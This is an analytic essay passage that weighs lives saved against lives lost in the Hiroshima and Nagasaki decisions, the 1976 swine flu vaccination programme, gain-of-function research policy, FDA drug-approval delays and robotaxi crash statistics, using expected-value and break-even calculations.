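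Waiting would have killed people too. The Americans planned to drop more bombs on Japan before the Tokyo landing than they had dropped on Germany in the whole war. A single raid on Tokyo in March 1945 had killed 83,793 people, according to Correll, and the blockade was cutting off food as well as fuel. The Joint War Plans Committee told Truman that it could not estimate the losses from a campaign without an invasion, because it could not predict when Japan would give up. It feared that the war would be long and still end in an invasion.

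The war was also killing people outside Japan. The blog Far Outliers (2015) reproduces a passage arguing that any estimate of lives saved must include hundreds of thousands of soldiers and civilians in China, Manchuria and other places that Japan still occupied. This is a strong objection to critics who compare the bombs with a blockade and count only Japanese and American deaths. The passage's estimate of about 20 million Japanese deaths in an invasion is less convincing, since that is more than a quarter of the population and twice Shockley's upper figure.

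A Soviet attack might have ended the war sooner. The Soviet Union had promised to attack Japan, and it did so on 9 August, a few hours before the Nagasaki bomb. Because the attack and both bombs came within days of each other, nobody can be sure how much each contributed to the surrender. If the Soviet attack would have been enough by itself, the bombs saved very few people. But if the United States had relied on it, Soviet and Japanese soldiers would have gone on killing each other in Manchuria for as long as Japan held out. The Americans also worried that a longer Soviet campaign would bring the kind of Soviet control then spreading through Eastern Europe.

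Offering Japan better terms might also have helped. The Allies demanded unconditional surrender, but the draft declaration that Stimson sent to Truman on 2 July would have let the Japanese keep their emperor. The declaration that the Allies issued from Potsdam was much less explicit about this. If that promise had brought a quick peace, it would have been the least deadly course. But even after Hiroshima, Japan's military leaders also demanded that there be no occupation, that Japan disarm its own forces and that Japanese courts try any war criminals. Because their strategy was to make an invasion look so deadly that the Allies would soften their demands, an early concession might have persuaded them to hold out for another. A peace that left them in charge might also have led to a later war, and a count of deaths in 1945 would not include the deaths from that war.

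Some scientists wanted to warn the Japanese or demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city. A demonstration would have killed few people or none, but it would have caused some delay and used one of very few bombs. It also might not have persuaded Japan to surrender, since even Hiroshima did not do so within three days. But three days gave a divided government little time to find out what had happened and agree on a response.

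The Americans could have combined these courses, and trying them did not mean giving up the bomb. They could have offered clearer terms, waited for the Soviet attack and used the bomb later if Japan still refused. The Kyushu landing was 12 weeks away when they bombed Hiroshima. Suppose that such an attempt had a probability *p* of ending the war, and that *d* people would have died during it who would have lived if Japan had surrendered at once. If the attempt failed, the Americans would then drop the bombs and kill 210,000 people. The expected toll is

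$$d + 210{,}000\,(1-p)$$

which is lower than 210,000 whenever *d* is less than 210,000 × *p*. The casualties of an invasion have dropped out of the calculation altogether. With an even chance of success, the attempt would have been worth making as long as it cost fewer than 105,000 lives. If we assume, purely for illustration, that the war was killing 50,000 people a month, the Americans could have afforded to wait about two months. This supports a short delay to try other means, but not a blockade lasting well into 1946. The formula also assumes that the bombs would have ended the war whenever they fell, which favours waiting if a later bombing might have failed, and favours bombing at once if the same doubt applied in August only to the alternatives.

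 If the bombs might have failed at either date, both courses could still have ended in an invasion.

All these sums count a Japanese death the same as an American one, which Truman had not proposed to do. His stated aim was to save American lives, and on that standard almost any number would have been enough, since the bombs cost the Americans hardly any. The New Atlantis asks what reasonable commander would sacrifice even 20,000 of his soldiers if he had an alternative that cost fewer. The larger figures become important only when the defence has to justify the Japanese deaths as well. (The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that no figure could do so, because deliberately killing the innocent as a means to an end is murder.)

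Nagasaki needs a separate calculation because by then the first bomb had already fallen and the Soviet Union was attacking. A Shepherd Express review of Giangreco's later book reports his view that surrender became possible only with the second bomb. He may be right, but at the same illustrative rate of 50,000 deaths a month, waiting another week to find out would have meant about 12,000 deaths, while the second bomb killed 70,000 people. Waiting would have been the better choice if there was more than about a one-in-six chance that Japan would surrender that week without the second bomb.

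## Estimating uncertain threats: swine flu vaccination and research on dangerous viruses

The planners of 1945 could estimate casualties by scaling up the losses of earlier battles. In 1976, American health officials had to decide whether to vaccinate the whole country against an epidemic that might never come, and their evidence for it was an outbreak at one army camp. Virologists later had the same difficulty in debating experiments that make viruses more dangerous, because there was no record of laboratory-made pandemics from which to estimate their frequency.

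### From 13 patients to a million deaths

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with flu. One refused to go to the hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. The Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he and three others had a swine flu virus. Experts believed a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed an estimated 546,000 Americans (*Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*). The best account of what officials did next is Neustadt and Fineberg's *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a study commissioned by a later health secretary.

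The virus had passed from person to person, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. But by March, investigators had confirmed only 13 cases, all at Fort Dix, and could find nobody elsewhere in the world who had caught the virus from another person. Blood tests suggested that far more recruits had been infected without falling seriously ill, so the death rate was probably much lower than the one in 13 among confirmed cases. *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, a memoir by the man who then directed the government's infectious-disease institute, puts the number of infections at about 200, while Neustadt and Fineberg write of up to 500. One death among 200 to 500 infections is a rate of 0.2% to 0.5%, though a single death is very little to base a rate on.

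The CDC's outside advisers met on 10 March. Most of them later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but nobody mentioned a number at the meeting. Few expected anything as deadly as the 1918 pandemic. The virus had been mild when doctors last saw it in the 1920s, and antibiotics could now treat the bacterial pneumonia that had killed many of the victims. The warning was then passed up through the government.

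| Date in 1976 | Who gave the warning | What he told his superiors or the public |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | David Sencer, director of the CDC | There is a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu |
| 15 March | James Dickson, a senior health official | The probability is "unknown" |
| 15 March | David Mathews, health secretary | The virus is projected to kill one million Americans |
| 24 March | President Gerald Ford | There is a "very real possibility" of an epidemic |
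| 19 July | Theodore Cooper, assistant secretary for health | A pandemic is still possible and its probability still unknown |

Mathews's figure of a million deaths was roughly the American toll of 1918, doubled because the population had doubled. He had to assume that the virus would spread, that it would be as deadly as in 1918, and that modern medicine would make no difference. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that spread and severity need separate probabilities. If an adviser gave each a 2% probability, the chance of another 1918 was 0.04%, and the expected number of deaths was 400. At 20% each, the expected number was 40,000. Including milder pandemics would raise both figures. *Heading Off the Next Pandemic* puts American deaths at 70,000 in the 1957 pandemic and 34,000 in the 1968 pandemic.

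Mathews had asked for the probability, and Dickson told him it was unknown. Mathews took this to mean it was above zero, which he thought was enough reason to act. He explained afterwards that no politician could tell voters after a disaster that he had done nothing because the chance was only 2% or 5%. He was probably right about the voters, but acting on any probability above zero is a sound rule for saving lives only if the action itself is harmless. Reuel Stallones, one of the CDC's advisers, described the choice as a table with four boxes, in which the only bad outcome was a pandemic without a vaccination programme. He counted a programme without a pandemic as good for public health, which left no room for side effects.

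Officials who describe a probability only as unknown also have no estimate to lower when the threat recedes. By July there had been no new cases for months, and most specialists sensed that the odds were dropping week by week. When Ford asked Cooper whether anything had changed, Cooper could truthfully answer that it had not. Ford took this as conclusive and pressed Congress to keep the programme going.

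### A bad decision or bad luck

Vaccination began on 1 October, and more than 40 million people had received the vaccine by mid-December. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), a defence by two of the men who ran the programme, puts the number at 45 million. In November, doctors in Minnesota and Alabama reported vaccinated patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often paralyses people and sometimes kills them. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December. Early data suggested that vaccination made the syndrome 11 times more likely, though the risk was still only about one in 105,000, and the risk of dying from it about one in two million. For 40 million people, those rates come to about 380 cases, some 350 more than would be expected without vaccination, and about 20 deaths. The pandemic never came, and doctors found only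 one further case, in Missouri, that they could not trace directly to pigs.

The programme killed about 20 people and saved nobody, or almost nobody, from swine flu. That is a bad outcome, but it does not prove that the decision was bad. Someone who puts the chance of a pandemic at 2% to 20% thinks there probably won't be one, so the absence of a pandemic is no evidence that they were wrong. A decision should be judged by what the people who made it knew, or could have found out, at the time.

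One way to test the decision is to work out its break-even probability, which is the switching value for a probability: the chance of a pandemic at which vaccination would cost as many lives as it saved. Suppose that officials had vaccinated 200 million people. At one death in two million, the vaccine would have killed 100 of them. Suppose also that a pandemic would have been no worse than that of 1968, with 34,000 deaths, and that the vaccine would have prevented half of them. The break-even probability is then

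$$\frac{100}{17{,}000} \approx 0.6\%$$

Mass vaccination was a good bet compared with doing nothing. Even the most sceptical adviser's estimate of 2% was three times the break-even probability, which falls to 0.02% for a pandemic that would kill a million people.

Officials did not know about the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome in March, and Ford's advisers had presumed that the vaccine was safe. They were lucky that the risk was small. With a 2% chance of a mild pandemic, the expected gain was 340 lives, so the programme would have caused more deaths than it prevented, on average, if the vaccine had killed more than about one person in 590,000. The true death rate was less than a third of that. Neustadt and Fineberg think officials could have found signs of most of the trouble that followed if they had looked. After the first Minnesota case, a state immunisation officer searched the medical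 literature and found earlier reports of the syndrome in people who had received flu vaccine.

The decision's worst fault was combining two choices with different deadlines. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, so they needed an order within about two weeks. The choice of whether to inject 200 million people could have waited longer. Sencer put both into a single "go or no go" recommendation, and officials who doubted it feared that his memo would leak if they rejected it. The reasoning would have been just as poor if a pandemic had arrived that winter, even though the public would have regarded Sencer and Ford as heroes.

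### Making the vaccine without giving it

Russell Alexander, a public health professor at the March meeting, asked what evidence would make the government stop preparing to vaccinate everybody and stockpile the vaccine instead. A *New York Times* reporter who was there recalled that nobody answered him.

Sencer's staff had already considered a stockpile and rejected it. The vaccine took two weeks to produce immunity, and in that time flu could spread through a city and travel by air to others. They were right that waiting would have cost lives if the pandemic came. The benefit of waiting was that if it did not come, nobody would suffer the side effects. Let *p* be the chance of a pandemic and *L* the number of additional people who would die in it because vaccination started late. On the figures above, vaccinating in advance is better than stockpiling only if

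$$pL > 100\,(1-p)$$

With *p* at 20%, vaccinating in advance would be justified if a late start led to at least 400 more deaths. At 2%, the threshold would be 4,900, or 29% of the 17,000 lives that the vaccine could save in a mild pandemic. A loss that large is quite plausible. State officials who were sceptical of the programme told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and completed vaccination within two months of a new outbreak, but many people could have died in that time. So in March, Sencer had a respectable case for planning to vaccinate early.

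By October the case for vaccinating was much weaker. If eight months without another outbreak had lowered the chance of a pandemic to 0.2%, starting the injections would have been justified only if a late start would have led to at least 49,900 deaths, more than the 1968 pandemic caused in the United States. Only someone who still feared a pandemic like that of 1918 could defend starting. That fear had some basis. Sencer and Millar note that in 1918 several months passed between the first outbreak at an army camp in April and the widespread outbreaks in late summer. They concede that the decision to start vaccinating because of the Fort Dix outbreak deserves "serious question and debate", but maintain that overreaction is better than underreaction when lives are at stake.

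That principle supports ordering the vaccine more strongly than it supports using it. Neustadt and Fineberg accept that the government could start manufacturing at the first hint of a killer virus, but they call all-out action without manifest danger a mistake. They suggest that Sencer could have announced a trigger for vaccination, such as a second outbreak of a given size. A trigger lets the government prepare without committing to vaccinate, and it requires everyone to discuss in advance what would change their minds. It would also have protected the CDC's reputation. People are less likely to listen to the next warning after a false alarm, and a count of deaths in 1976 leaves out anyone who dies later because a warning was ignored.

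The new health secretary, Joseph Califano, followed something like this approach in February 1977. A different flu had broken out in a Miami nursing home, and the only vaccine against it came mixed with the swine flu vaccine. Califano released the mixture for the elderly and the chronically ill. The risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome had not changed since December, but these people now faced a flu that was spreading.

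### Estimating the risk of a laboratory pandemic

H5N1 bird flu killed more than 60% of the people known to have caught it in the early 2000s, but it rarely passed between people. Scientists worried that it might evolve to spread more easily. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* recounts how two laboratories created viruses that spread more easily among mammals. They wanted to learn which genetic changes made this possible, so that health agencies could watch for those changes in nature. The lives-saved argument for such gain-of-function research is that it will help the world detect or prepare for the next pandemic. The danger is that an accident or a malicious person could start one.

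*The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) defines a potential pandemic pathogen as one that might be both highly contagious and highly deadly and is not currently present in the human population. The usual way to estimate the danger is to multiply the yearly chance of a pandemic by the number of people it would kill.

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby published the best-known version in 2014. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, quotes a summary of their results. Lipsitch and Inglesby used records of infections in high-security laboratories to estimate a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of creating a pandemic for each year that one laboratory operates. They estimated that such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, the latter about a fifth of the world's population at the time.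 The summary multiplies these figures to get 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. But 0.01% of 2 million is 200, so the 2,000 must combine the lowest death toll with the higher probability. The range is wide mostly because the estimated death toll varies 700-fold, while the probability varies only tenfold.

Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the bird flu experiments, replied that his laboratory's precautions would reduce the risk to one pandemic every 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply one every 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years, so the two estimates differ by a factor of between 3 million and 33 million. Both are estimates of how often a pandemic would occur, so the gap doesn't depend on the death toll. Even with the worst toll of 1.4 billion, Fouchier's probability gives about 0.04 expected deaths a year, or one every 24 years.

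Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards can easily reduce an estimated risk by a factor of millions. Three precautions that each fail once in 300 times will all fail together once in 27 million times, if their failures are unrelated. But one careless or badly trained worker might defeat all three. If that happens once in 1,000 times, the three precautions reduce the risk by a factor of about 1,000, however good each one is. Doubt about the calculation has a similar effect. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that Fouchier's reasoning is mistaken and Lipsitch and Inglesby's probability is correct. That possibility alone implies a pandemic every 1 million to 10 million years, which is thousands of times more often than Fouchier's figure implies. The risk may well be much lower in a good laboratory than in an average one, but nobody has enough evidence to defend a number like one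 in 33 billion.

Accident records cannot settle the dispute either. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* cites American data for 2004 to 2010, when laboratories working with dangerous organisms and toxins filed 639 reports of possible releases. Eleven involved an infected worker, and none of the 11 died or infected anyone else. This is reassuring about ordinary accidents, but if each infection had a one-in-five chance of spreading, there would still be about a 9% chance that none of the 11 spread. Some organisms on the government's list of dangerous agents, such as anthrax, also hardly pass between people at all.

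In October 2014, the United States government stopped funding gain-of-function work on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, pending an independent assessment, according to the minutes of its biosecurity advisory board, NSABB (2016). The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific conducted the assessment. Its principal investigator, Casagrande (2016), explained in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* that the firm measured how much risk the modified viruses added to that of research on natural strains. It quantified the risk of accidents, partly quantified the risk of deliberate misuse, and assessed the benefits separately.

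*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports Gryphon's main estimates that an accident in American research of this type had a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year of starting a pandemic, and that an escaped natural flu virus could kill 4 million to 80 million people. Multiplying the lowest figures gives 80 expected deaths a year, and multiplying the highest gives 80,000. Gryphon's probability is for the whole United States, while Lipsitch and Inglesby's is for one laboratory. If ten laboratories did this work, Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures would imply a national probability 10 to 50 times as high as Gryphon's.

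### How a tenfold error changes the answer

Gryphon did not express the benefits as lives saved, so nobody could subtract its estimate of expected deaths from them. Suppose, for illustration, that the research would save an average of 5,000 lives a year and that an accidental pandemic would kill 10 million people.

| Yearly chance of an accidental pandemic | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved, after subtracting deaths |
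|---|---|---|
| 0.002% | 200 | 4,800 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | −5,000 |

If the chance is 0.01%, the research saves 4,000 lives a year on average, but if it is 0.1%, the research leads to 5,000 additional deaths a year. Both probabilities are within Gryphon's range, so two people could accept the same assessment and benefits and still reach opposite conclusions.

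They could not learn from experience who was right. If the yearly chance of a pandemic is 0.1%, the chance of a decade without one is 99%, and if it is 0.01%, the chance is 99.9%. It would take about 3,000 years without a pandemic to rule out the higher figure with reasonable confidence. When the feared event is this rare, a safe record is weak evidence, unlike the yearly death counts for inoculation. This is also one reason estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe remain so far apart.

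An analyst should therefore report a range instead of a single figure, and carry it through to the conclusion. Averaging 0.01% and 0.1% would hide from readers that the answer depends on which figure is right. It also helps to start from the break-even probability, which is the number of lives the research saves divided by the number an accident would kill. In this example it is 0.05%, or one pandemic in 2,000 years. A committee can't know the true chance exactly, but it can ask whether the evidence shows that it is comfortably below one in 2,000. The analyst should also use a range for the death toll. If an accident would kill 4 million people, the break-even probability is 0.125%, and all of Gryphon's range is below it. If it would kill 80 million, the break-even probability is about 0.006%, and most of the range is above it.

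As with the bombings of Japan, the number of lives saved depends on the alternative. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, invoke the Nuremberg Code, a statement of research ethics that requires experiments endangering human life to offer benefits that safer methods cannot achieve. If safer research with the same money would save 4,000 of the 5,000 lives, the dangerous experiments can be credited with only the other 1,000, and the break-even probability falls to 0.01%. A defender of the experiments would have to show what they reveal that other methods would miss.

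Waiting for evidence would have served the government well in 1976, but it is less useful for research on dangerous viruses. After a second flu outbreak, the government would still have had time to act, whereas the first clear sign that a laboratory had underestimated its risk might be a pandemic. A decision point can still help if it comes before the dangerous experiment. Funders could require a laboratory to test its safety procedures on harmless organisms, or to show that safer studies had failed to answer the research question, before they approved the experiment.

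### American policy in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, President Trump ordered the National Institutes of Health and other agencies to suspend or review projects that might involve what the government calls dangerous gain-of-function research. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects were suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so the potential death toll from an accident is much smaller than for a new flu.

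A government-wide policy followed, dated 20 July 2026 and announced on 28 July. It bans federal funding for seven categories of research, including work that makes pathogens more transmissible or better at evading the immune system. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) interprets the ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's. The ban also covers attempts to recreate the 1918 virus. The government has in effect decided that no projected benefit can justify the risk of research in these categories.

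Scientists can still seek funding for research that might fall into one of the categories. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that they must submit an analysis of risks and benefits and a plan to reduce the risks, and that an independent body must review the project. The policy replaces rules from 2024 that relied mainly on lists of pathogens, and it can apply to any biological agent. This makes sense in principle, since the danger depends on what an experiment might produce as well as on the agent it starts with. But it leaves more to judgement, and agencies have until November 2026 to issue detailed guidance. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, says in the Chinese article that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall accused the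 government of trying to frighten scientists away from all research on infectious disease.

The ban applies to federal money. The administration would need a law from Congress to control privately funded research, and it cannot stop other governments from paying for the same experiments. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* assumes that the United States does a quarter of the world's research of this kind. If that is right and laboratories elsewhere are equally safe, ending all such research in the United States would leave three-quarters of the risk.

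## Counting deaths caused by delay: drug approval and self-driving cars

A government also takes a risk when it bans or delays a dangerous product, because people may die whom the product would have saved. Drug regulators and their critics have argued about such deaths for half a century.

A regulator can approve a drug that harms patients or does nothing for them, or hold back a drug that would have saved them. Statisticians call approving a useless drug a type I error and rejecting a useful one a type II error. For a trial of a given size, a stricter standard of proof makes type I errors rarer and type II errors more common. A larger trial can reduce both, but it takes longer, and patients go without the drug in the meantime.

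The victims of a bad approval are much easier to identify than the victims of a delayed one. A child injured by a drug has a medical record and parents who can testify to a legislature. When a man dies of a heart attack while a heart drug awaits approval, his family has probably never heard of the drug, and no doctor could say whether it would have saved him. Officials therefore hear far more about harmful approvals than about harmful delays, which gives them a reason to be too cautious. This is a good argument for trying to count the deaths from delay, but it doesn't show that there are many.

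### Thalidomide and the price of caution

In the late 1950s, doctors in Europe and elsewhere gave pregnant women a sedative called thalidomide. The usual estimate is that it harmed roughly 10,000 babies, many of whom had severely shortened limbs. Few were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve the drug without better evidence of its safety. Congress responded in 1962 with a law that also required manufacturers to prove that a new drug worked. But Kelsey had stopped thalidomide under the old law, so her decision is excellent evidence for testing whether drugs are safe but much weaker evidence for requiring proof that they work.

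The economist Sam Peltzman estimated what that requirement cost. American companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, weighed the value of the missing drugs against the money that patients no longer wasted on useless ones. He found that the loss was much larger than the saving, with a net effect like a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), an admiring profile in a libertarian magazine, put the cost at $300–400 million a year in preventable sickness and death. Both figures value the harm in money, so any number of deaths attributed to Peltzman depends on a further calculation.

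He assumes that without the law, companies would have kept introducing drugs at about the old rate. The rate might have fallen anyway, for instance because chemists had already found the easiest drugs. Later economists therefore compared the United States with Britain, where any scientific slowdown would also have appeared but the American law did not apply. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), which argues that the FDA does more harm than good, adds a comparison with off-label prescribing, in which doctors use an approved drug for a use the FDA has not reviewed. This comparison is helpful, but those drugs have already passed a safety review for another use, so their record can't show what would happen without one.

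According to Reason, Peltzman also compared the harm from delay with the benefit of using two more years of testing to prevent a "typical" disaster such as thalidomide. Thalidomide may be a poor guide to what testing prevents, because its effects were so unusual that doctors traced them to the drug within a few years. A drug that made heart attacks slightly deadlier could kill more people before anyone noticed.

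### The beta-blocker count

Critics of slow drug approval most often cite beta-blockers, which slow the heart. When the FDA approved one called timolol for heart attack survivors in 1981, it estimated that the drug could save up to 10,000 lives a year. Critics replied that the agency must have let up to 10,000 people a year die while European doctors already had such drugs. By that reasoning, a seven-year delay would have killed up to 70,000 people.

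The delay probably caused deaths, but the multiplication is correct only if American doctors would have given the drugs to heart attack survivors throughout those years. The trial that established timolol's benefit was not published until 1981. Earlier trials had produced hints of a benefit, and some doctors, though hardly all, would have acted on them. A more permissive FDA might also have approved practolol, a beta-blocker that British doctors began using in 1970. It damaged some patients' eyes, in a few cases blinding them, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

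Doctors can harm patients by assuming that a treatment works. In the 1980s, many doctors also gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, expecting to prevent sudden deaths. When researchers tested two of these drugs against a placebo, the patients who took them died more than twice as often as those who took the placebo.

Counts of deaths caused by delay usually start from a drug that turned out well. Suppose ten drugs look equally promising, but three would each save 1,000 lives a year, six would do nothing, and one would kill 1,500 people a year. Two years of trials would show which is which. Releasing all ten drugs immediately would save 6,000 people over those two years and kill 3,000 others, so the delay causes a net loss of 3,000 lives. A count based only on the three successful drugs would put the loss at 6,000. A country that released all ten drugs and never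 tested them would save a net 1,500 lives a year, while a country that waited for the trials would save 3,000 a year from the third year on and catch up after four years.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, avoid hindsight by weighing the two errors before anyone knows whether the drug works. In simplified form, they look for the standard of proof that minimises

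$$P(\text{useless})\,\alpha\,C_1 + P(\text{useful})\,\beta\,C_2$$

Here *α* is the chance that a useless drug passes the trial, *β* is the chance that a useful one fails, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the harms each mistake causes. The usual standard sets *α* at 2.5% for every disease. But rejecting a good drug does far more harm when the disease is deadly and has no other treatment, so the best *α* should vary. The working-paper version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, used American data on the burden of each disease and put the best *α* at 27.9% for pancreatic cancer and below 2.5% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly.

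So the FDA could be much too cautious about one disease and slightly too lax about another. The exact percentages depend on how the researchers value side effects and lost years, but the case for varying the standard doesn't depend on them. Regulators have been slow to adopt the idea. In January 2026 the FDA issued guidance on Bayesian trials, which can combine new results with earlier evidence. The statistics blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) notes with some disappointment that the first approach the guidance proposes is still to control the type I error rate.

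### RAND's case for imperfect cars

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated the cost of delay for a technology that hardly anyone was using yet. More than 37,000 people had died on American roads in 2016. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) illustrates their model with two scenarios:

| | Release early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
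| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% better | About 90% better |
| Cars become about 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars account for 80% of miles driven | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The difference is 520,000 lives. Early release saved more lives in the long run under all 500 combinations of assumptions that Kalra and Groves tried. In the short run, it did so in "nearly all conditions", according to the full report, as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

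The result depends on the assumption that early release speeds up improvement. Self-driving software learns from the situations it encounters, so cars that drive more miles should get safer sooner. A rough version of the model shows how much this assumption matters. It assumes that 37,000 people a year would die without the cars, that the cars' share of driving grows linearly at RAND's pace, and that cars released in 2020 improve steadily until 2035.

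| What happens | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Release in 2020, cars 90% safer by 2035 | 780,000 |
| Wait, cars 90% safer by 2040 | 400,000 |
| Wait, but cars become 90% safer by 2035 anyway | 530,000 |
| Release in 2020, cars never get beyond 10% safer | 90,000 |
| Release in 2020, backlash keeps cars off the road from 2025 to 2050 | 180,000 |

These totals are lower than RAND's, partly because road deaths do not rise in this version, but early release still saves nearly twice as many lives as waiting. About a third of the advantage comes from faster learning, and the rest comes from people starting to buy the cars sooner. But if the early cars stopped improving, waiting would be far better. The two policies would save the same number of lives if the early cars levelled off at about 46% safer than human drivers.

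Early release could hold back improvement if companies grew complacent, or if a terrible crash turned the public against the cars. Kalra warned that such a backlash might halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all, and she thought the right policy probably lay between the two scenarios. In the rough model, early release is the better choice unless the chance of a 25-year backlash is above about 63%. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was a co-founder of a self-driving vehicle company when she did the research, and said that this had no influence on the report.

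### Musk's accusation and Tesla's numbers

In October 2016, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told reporters that if their negative articles dissuaded people from using autonomous vehicles, they were killing people. He was promoting a technology that Tesla's cars did not yet have. Their Autopilot system could steer and brake, but the driver had to supervise it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, warns that supervising such systems is monotonous and that many drivers trust them too much (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

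Tesla had said that summer that drivers using Autopilot had travelled 130 million miles with one known death, while American vehicles averaged one death every 94 million miles. Critics objected that the two sets of miles were very different. Drivers mostly used Autopilot on highways, which have fewer deaths per mile than other roads. Teslas were new and well built, while the national average included old cars and motorcycles. Tesla owners were not typical drivers. They could also take over when the road became difficult, so some of the hardest miles did not count as Autopilot miles.

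Even without these problems, one death is too few to measure a fatality rate. The true rate could be anywhere from one death every 23 million miles to one every 5 billion. Musk therefore had no sound basis for saying that a reporter who discouraged someone from using Autopilot had caused deaths. If the critics were right about the comparison, the reporter might have prevented some deaths.

### What the crash records show

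The criticisms of Tesla are a useful checklist for later comparisons. The best of those comparisons concern Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and now runs driverless taxis. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises Waymo's peer-reviewed studies. Over 7.1 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had. A study published in 2025 covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. The overall reduction in injury crashes was 79%, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

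Waymo employees led those studies, so an independent check is valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from IIHS, examined federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contact, such as scraping the underside of a car while entering a car park, whereas human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read every description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads involving self-driving cars from all companies, 159 met this standard, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo.

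| Crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that people would report | 1.28 | 4.06 | 32% (25–40%) |
| Non-fatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 19% (11–32%) |
| Involving a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 119% (38–369%) |
| Fatal | 0 | 0.02 | Too few to compare |

The first two results are strong because even the upper ends of their intervals are far below 100%. The cyclist figure is very uncertain because it is based on three crashes. Excluding motorways, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in the period, and human drivers in the same areas drove about 222 billion. Waymo drove mostly in Phoenix and San Francisco, which could distort the total, but weighting the human rates to match its mix of cities still gives a reduction of about 67%.

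The estimated safety benefit of robotaxis in San Francisco depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, using a human rate of 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use a rate of 1.27. Waymo's higher figure is defensible because it includes an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars do most of their driving. With the lower human rate and the IIHS count of Waymo's crashes, the reduction is about 76%. Both methods favour the robotaxis, but the gap matters when estimating how many injuries they prevent.

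Other differences matter less than one might expect. Nearly half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, which reduces injuries but can't explain the fall in crashes of all kinds. To account for vehicle age, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's insurance claims with those for cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and found that Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This makes it the right baseline for estimating the effect of replacing typical drivers, but too low a standard for judging how safe a car could be.

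By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (about 3 instead of about 58). It does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because, it says, there are still too few miles. At the human rate in the IIHS data, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 fatal crashes, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of having none. Over 271 million miles, that fleet would be expected to have about six. If Waymo's cars had been in three, that could mean they were twice as safe as human drivers, but human drivers would also have a 15% chance of three or fewer.

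### Cruise, and the cars that never went on sale

Cruise, owned by General Motors, was Waymo's main American rival until October 2023. That month, another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her and then dragged her as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because officials said the company had not been open with them about the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere the same month, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024.

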